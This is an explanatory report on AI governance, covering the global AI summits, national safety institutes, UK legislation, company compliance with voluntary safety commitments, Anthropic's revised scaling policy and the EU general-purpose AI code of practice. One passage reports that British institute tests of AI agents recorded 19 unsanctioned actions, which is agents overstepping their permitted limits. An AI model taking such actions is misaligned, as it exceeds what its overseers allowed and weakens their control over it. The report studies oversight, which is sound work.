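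The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was much larger. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes hundreds of thousands of participants, including the leaders of Brazil, France and Spain and the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Few Chinese delegates came because the dates clashed with Chinese New Year, but China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States and Britain. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 endorsements, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and international organisations, presumably because some signed later.

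The Indian hosts took "welfare for all, happiness for all" as their principle. The declaration's seven pillars include training workers, widening access to AI, economic growth, and trustworthy and energy-efficient systems. Governments with little computing power had a reasonable case for this agenda. Participants at Bletchley had already pointed out that AI would affect developing countries that lacked the means to build it.

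Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the event also brought a $200 billion boost. Such figures are hard to attribute to a summit, because companies can delay announcing spending they have already planned until heads of government are in the room. The long list of endorsements is also weak evidence of agreement on safety, because a government opposed to AI regulation can sign a non-binding text on growth and access without giving anything up.

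The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Switzerland's two priorities are prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations with nearly six million Swiss francs of federal money, as ICTjournal reported in *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

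Britain is also trying the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, which it chairs in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four aims: human control over AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and use of AI for good. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. American support looks doubtful. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

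### The institutes, the science report and the safety frameworks

Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute at Bletchley as the first in the world. It grew out of a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI that the government had set up earlier in 2023. The United States announced its own institute on the first day of the summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Both governments were already acting on AI, so the summit probably affected the timing and prominence of the two institutes more than their existence.

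The summits did more to spread AI safety institutes to other countries. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), the annex that leaders agreed at Seoul, refers back to the testing session at Bletchley. Freshfields lists a new network of institutes among the results. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had all founded institutes by the end of 2024. None of the leading models came from these countries, and joining the network gave their governments a reason to build expertise that they might otherwise have left to the United States and the United Kingdom.

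The American institute then signed formal testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also relies on voluntary agreements. Its tests have given officials information they could not have looked up. In July 2026 it ran 122 tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions but no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

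Voluntary access can end without notice. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without having let the British institute test it, though similar American organisations had been given access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first such omission for an Anthropic model. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might hold back new models until American officials had reviewed them.

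In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he credited conversations with the American government for this access. He also acknowledged that a country using "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last. Three years after Bletchley, access depended at least as much on relations with the American government as on what the companies had promised at the summit.

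The International AI Safety Report is the lasting product that depended most on a summit. Governments agreed to support it on the second day at Bletchley, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, with advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. An interim version came out before Seoul and the first full edition before Paris. The 2026 report was the second full edition (Wiggin, *International AI Safety Report published*, 2026). The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, so some international survey of the evidence would probably have appeared without the summit, but later.

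The report's effect on policy is harder to establish. It is meant to inform policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). This may have helped it keep the support of governments with very different views, but it also means there are no proposals to compare with later laws.

The summits deserve only part of the credit for the safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before any summit. The British government then asked leading developers for their safety policies, and seven companies published them the week before Bletchley. OpenAI released a fuller framework that December, and Google DeepMind released one a few days before Seoul. These three companies might well have published frameworks without a summit. The timing of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's frameworks is better evidence of the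 summits' influence, because all three came out in early February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. If the companies had planned to publish anyway, they would have had no particular reason to choose that week.

### Britain's own legislation

In October 2023 Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate AI. Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and won the general election of July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament, ministers said they would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" but did not list a bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* pointed out that no bill had appeared by September 2026 under Keir Starmer or his successor, Burnham.

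The institute, Bletchley's main institutional success, also gave ministers a reason to put off a law. They repeatedly cited it when MPs and peers asked for stronger measures. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the government would require independent safety assessments before companies developed systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use while the institute built up the evidence on risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September members of the House of Lords proposed a power to shut down a rogue model in an emergency. The government rejected it, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and again pointing to the institute's work, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

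Parliament did pass narrower measures. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring unregulated chatbots under legal requirements, as a minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This power concerns how people use a product and does not require anyone to test a frontier model before release. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the advocacy group ControlAI drafted it. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked.

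The government's position was unsettled that autumn. Burnham had abolished the technology department, and ministers admitted that parts of it had not yet been reassigned, according to Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, as IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

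Later that month, the government made a more concrete proposal. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, testing will no longer legally depend on a company's consent, but the government may struggle to enforce the clause against an American developer.

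Participants at the Bletchley summit in 2023 discussed government testing, proof of safety and "gates" before deployment. Three years later, on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps, including the lack of safety evidence before release, a legal right of access to models and any power to halt a deployment.

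## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

Companies more reliably keep promises that take little money or effort, or that suit their business, than promises that could delay a product. For many promises, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept them. Researchers have looked closely at two sets of commitments, those companies made to the White House from 2023 and those they made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

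### The White House commitments

In May 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) reports that the companies' executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met President Biden in private. Biden said the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (WilmerHale, 2023).

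The commitments were meant as a stopgap, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that the administration was also developing an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

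Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders could have signed without covering any of its models. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

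The table lists the eight promises and the companies' average score for each, as reported in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Promise | Number of checks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
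| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

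### How the study scored sixteen companies

The White House did not define what would count as keeping a promise, so Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no check. For the promise on model weights, they looked for secure storage, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which employees had access.

The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, such as safety policies, technical reports and blog posts. They searched for these by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of the researchers then separately scored each company on each check, 480 combinations in all. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so the wording of the promises left considerable room for interpretation.

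A company's overall score is the share of the 30 checks that it passed. OpenAI had the top score, 83%, with 25 passes. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, and the average was 53%. Apple came last with four passes, or 13%. It passed one check for belonging to a government-run AI safety consortium, as every signatory did, and the others for reporting its model's capabilities, advancing safety research and advancing privacy. Apple had signed only five months before it was assessed.

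This way of counting affects the results. Publishing information about models accounts for seven of the 30 checks and rewarding outsiders for two, so the first counts more than three times as much toward the total. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images, and passed all four checks on marking such content because they had nothing to mark. That gave each of them 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. But the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84% on this promise, higher than the average for any other promise.

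The promise to protect model weights scored worst, although the study gives two averages for it, 17% and 23%. The lower average fits the study's text, where Palantir passed none of the three checks, and the higher fits its table of scores, where Palantir passed all three. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence that satisfied any of the checks.

### Which companies did better, and why that is hard to explain

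The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' existing business practices fit the commitments better.

The effects of signing early and of joining the Forum are hard to separate, because all six Forum members were among the seven early signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, which counts against the idea that signing early was enough to make a company behave better. The Forum's members also have large research, legal and policy teams that can produce the documents the study looked for.

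The results on information sharing bear most directly on dialogue with government. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, met their standard for sharing information with officials beyond what they had told the public. Both passed because of their testing agreements with the American AI Safety Institute. All 16 belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it. There was therefore no public sign that the other 14 companies had shared such information, which was the main thing officials stood to gain.

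Some companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave it no credit because the promise concerned information beyond what companies make public. Salesforce cited its programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

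The study measures what companies disclose, which is an imperfect guide to what they do. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in public. A high score can also mislead, because the researchers did not check whether the companies' documents were true. They also did not compare companies' conduct before and after signing, so we can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything.

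Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The White House set up no way to monitor what companies did or report it to the public. The best available check on these eight commitments, which are among the most prominent in AI policy, is a review of company websites by a group of academics.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The main promise at Seoul was much easier to verify. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. By early 2026, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of these frameworks.

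The six that had published nothing were 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (China), Mistral AI (France), Inflection AI (United States) and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories failed to keep the promise, apparently including IBM and Samsung.

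Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit opened. Of the other 17 companies, nine have published one since. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four frameworks in September 2024. The fourth was from Magic, a start-up that had published its policy in July. Most of the others came later, several just before the deadline. Nvidia missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft until August 2025.

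A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers were at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%.

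These marks are low partly because the standard is high. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most of them could improve a lot without inventing anything. Reviewers disagree about the order. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at conduct beyond the frameworks. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that SaferAI then ranked third.

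The most serious weakness is in how the frameworks define thresholds. At Seoul the companies promised to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, but every framework scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Under most frameworks, the company also only "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", which makes it very difficult to show that it has broken its promise.

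xAI's case illustrates the problem. Its draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, as Stelling and colleagues note. The final framework, published the next month, left those thresholds out. There is no proof that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a company can only change a standard this easily if nobody else has to approve the change. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model's test results and limits, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

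In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians made a similar complaint about Google, signing an open letter that accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model card weeks later. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models. The parliamentarians wanted safety information made public when the model came out, while Google's reply was mainly about testing. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to be open about how they carry them out, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so it could not settle the argument.

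### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally rested on promises to strengthen safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

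Anthropic's pledge was weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, describes an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, the same level of capability without equivalent protection.

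Anthropic had also adjusted the policy in smaller ways. In 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards for the first time and, according to its list of changes, amended the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company deserves some credit for disclosing all this, since outsiders would have struggled to discover the late tests, but the longer interval and the amended standard both made the policy easier to meet.

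Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as securing model weights against theft by governments, are now recommendations for the industry.

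One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Anthropic also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest security alone. The research organisation RAND had said that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

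Holden Karnofsky helped invent responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that it would not have been a good idea for Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years, while other developers carried on. He also thinks the old policy distorted the company's assessment of risk. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a company to stop work, its staff would have a reason to conclude that the model had not.

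That last argument is convincing, but it also counts against letting companies decide for themselves when they have crossed a threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which a company admits high risk and then justifies a release would attract much less attention.

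Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new version more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. The new policy also requires Anthropic to report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic still chooses what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

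The change is hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed at Seoul, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds. In April 2026 it added a sentence to the policy saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it had always been free to do so. The old policy had value because it suggested that Anthropic would have to pause in some circumstances.

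### When it pays to keep a promise

A simple model accounts for much of this record. A company keeps a promise when its own benefit from doing so, plus the expected cost of being caught breaking it, exceeds the cost of compliance:

B + p × L > C

B is the company's private benefit, and C is the cost of keeping the promise. The chance that outsiders detect a breach is p, and L is what the company would then lose in fines, customers, staff or reputation. The numbers in the table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

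| Promise | B | p | L | B + p × L | C | Does the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from ordinary criminals | 30 | 0.1 | 50 | 35 | 20 | Yes |
| Delay a risky model when rivals must also wait | 40 | 0.3 | 200 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Delay a risky model while rivals keep selling | 20 | 0.3 | 200 | 80 | 400 | No |

In the first row, outsiders are unlikely to spot a broken promise because they can't see inside the company's servers. The company protects its weights anyway, because they are among its most valuable property and the benefit of 30 exceeds the cost of 20 even if nobody is watching. A company can have a strong motive to protect its weights and almost none to publish how it does so, which is one reason the low scores for weight security in the White House study don't prove that security is poor.

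But a company will pay for security only up to the value of its own losses. If a stolen AI model helped someone attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, which B does not include. Stopping government hackers would also cost far more than 20. Under this model, companies will protect themselves against common thieves but not adequately against the most capable ones, which roughly matches what Anthropic has promised to do on its own.

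For a delay, B is the scandal and legal liability that the company avoids by not releasing a dangerous model. Everyone can see a release, but p is only 0.3 because outsiders can't easily tell whether the model had crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards were adequate. If rivals must wait as well, the company doesn't lose customers to them, and the delay costs 80. The company then keeps its promise, because doing so is slightly better for it than breaking the promise.

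If rivals have not signed, the company loses customers while it waits, which raises the cost of the delay from $80 million to $400 million. The benefit of waiting falls from $40 million to $20 million, because an accident with a competitor's model could still bring a public backlash against the whole industry. The company would then wait only if being caught would cost it more than $1.27 billion, or more than $380 million if outsiders were certain to detect a breach. For comparison, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues.

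A law that bound every competitor would move the company from the third row back to the second. It would then keep the promise, even if its character and its opinion of the risk stayed the same. This is why a developer can sincerely say that it will not stop alone but would accept a rule that stopped everyone. Williams and Freund conclude from this that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should campaign harder for regulation.

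The model omits the effect of a promise inside a company. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like its policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, from the engineers who run the models to the staff who handle complaints when a filter blocks a harmless question. A written commitment gave them a common goal and gave one executive the authority to pursue it. Karnofsky is an insider describing his own project, and he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. Still, his account describes how a promise that no law enforces can change conduct, at least where the burden is bearable.

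### Better promises, and promises as trials

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write commitments precisely enough to say what evidence would show that a company had kept them. The commitment to "protecting children", for example, was so vague that Meta was credited with keeping it for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also recommend fitting commitments to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that hardly develops models to guard model weights.

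The third proposal is for companies to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they have done and what they changed as a result. In the model, this would raise p. It would take little work, and Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its commitments with its actions. The White House adopted part of this advice in 2024, when it obtained promises to combat sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft, for instance, accepted different duties because they run different platforms.

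Better drafting would help most with promises that cost companies little to keep. It would do little for a promise to accept a costly delay, because the model suggests that even certain detection may not be enough to make a company keep it. Yoshua Bengio made a similar point at Seoul, where he welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that pose extreme risks but said that formal regulation would have to back it up, Computer Weekly reported.

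The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that they let governments try out a rule before imposing it. Karnofsky says this was one of his aims from the start, because a legislature could more easily require a safeguard that several developers had already adopted. He hoped voluntary practice would become the minimum standard if politicians were willing to act, but recognised that it might otherwise be the best available. His hope has been partly realised, as California, New York and the EU now expect developers of the most advanced models to have frameworks like the ones companies first wrote voluntarily.

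A law built on voluntary frameworks can also have the same faults. If a state fines companies for violating their own policies, companies have a reason to promise less, and careful lawyers will recommend words like "may consider". Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation under California's law. Legislators can avoid this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, but to do that well they need to know which commitments worked. They could have learned more from the White House commitments if the government had recorded what each company was doing when it signed and asked again a year later.

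## How did the EU turn consultation with developers into obligations?

The European Union legislated first and settled the details with developers afterwards. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm the most capable models could cause. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

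These duties are too general to follow without guidance. For example, a company must test its models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but Article 55 does not list the tests or specify who should run them. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which sets out specific steps for meeting the duties.

A company that declines to sign the EU code must still comply with the Act and work out for itself how to satisfy the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other companies have to show it by other means. By contrast, a company that refused to make promises to the White House in 2023 had no resulting obligation to the government.

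The Commission offers developers that sign the code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty, but no presumption that they comply, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

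### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, organised the drafting. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops.

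The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) drew on nearly 430 submissions. The chairs also acknowledged the Bletchley Declaration and the commitments companies had made at Seoul. Some of the draft's wording is very close to the Seoul text. For example, a company had to identify the point at which a risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards, and could withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Few other summit promises can be traced so directly into the drafting of a regulation.

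The draft was also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect. At Seoul, companies had promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their thresholds. The draft let them set out conditions for continuing, which might include a cost-benefit analysis.

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that by its third draft, the code drew largely on companies' existing practices and voluntary promises. Such a code would still have required many companies to change, since most safety frameworks fell well short of the best existing practice.

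### How two safety provisions changed

The table tracks the rules on outside testing and the list of risks a provider must assess. Both apply only to models with systemic risk.

| Version | Outside testing before release | Risks on the compulsory list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
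| Second draft, December 2024 | Included, but easier for companies to avoid than in the third draft | Still includes discrimination; a new second list of risks is optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required, with less room to opt out | Discrimination moves to the optional list; harmful manipulation stays |
| Final code, July 2025 | Required, with two exemptions | Cyberattack; the same four kinds of weapon; loss of control; harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks |

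The chairs were unsure about outside testing in the first draft, asking when it might be counterproductive and who would count as a suitable evaluator in such a young industry. The second draft gave more detail about what evaluators should receive. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a company paper, objected that giving them enough time, engineering support and computing, along with "non-restrictive" access to models, went far beyond the usual practice of admitting selected assessors under strict conditions.

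In the third draft, the chairs made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this, although it found the safeguards overall much weaker than in the first draft. Industry bodies called outside assessments burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

A second company paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional. It argued that the Act lets a company choose between internal and external testing, and that there were few expert assessors and no settled standards for judging their work. It proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when the model posed more risk than existing ones and the company lacked expertise of its own but could find qualified assessors.

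Neither paper names an author, but Microsoft probably wrote both. The lobbying register of Germany's parliament lists them under one project (Bundestag, 2025). The timestamp on that project's record matches, to the second, that of a change to Microsoft Deutschland's entry in the register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final code requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These exemptions resemble the first and third conditions in the paper, but they may not have come from it, because earlier drafts of the code already let companies opt out in some circumstances.

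The chairs did not accept the condition about a company's own expertise. That condition was probably the most important of the three, because every leading developer could have claimed to have enough experts and avoided outside testing.

Companies had more success lobbying on discrimination risks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The chairs made the change in the third draft, which required companies to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

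Seven members of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act for their political groups or committees objected to the change in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that Parliament and governments had agreed (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that the Act itself lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risk (CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025)).

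The drafters replied that a developer cannot know all the ways customers will use a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products with it should be responsible for human rights violations. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, a law firm's analysis, describes the final text as an attempt at compromise. The list of named risks still omits fundamental rights, but a company must also draw up its own list of other risks that could be systemic.

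The drafters' argument is reasonable. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants can check more easily than the developer whether the model rejects one ethnic group more often. But manipulation also depends on how customers use a model. The paper likely written by Microsoft made much the same argument about it, yet the chairs kept manipulation on the compulsory list. The chairs therefore refused some of what the companies asked for, but applied their own principle inconsistently.

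### The dispute over access

The European Commission describes the drafting of the code as inclusive and transparent. The code was mainly addressed to companies that provide models, so the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before the first draft appeared, according to the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The chairs said they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, and they published their open questions along with the text.

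Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the workshops gave those companies privileged access. It says that 15 American companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend. The group's sources said the AI Office had promised to share the minutes with them but did not.

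In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

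Short deadlines made it harder for small organisations to take part. Some had only one or two people following the whole process, and participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The European Writers' Council called the procedures flawed and favourable to industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker without them.

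The complaints continued as the drafting neared its end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claimed that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. The US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the government called the code excessively burdensome in its letter and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act.

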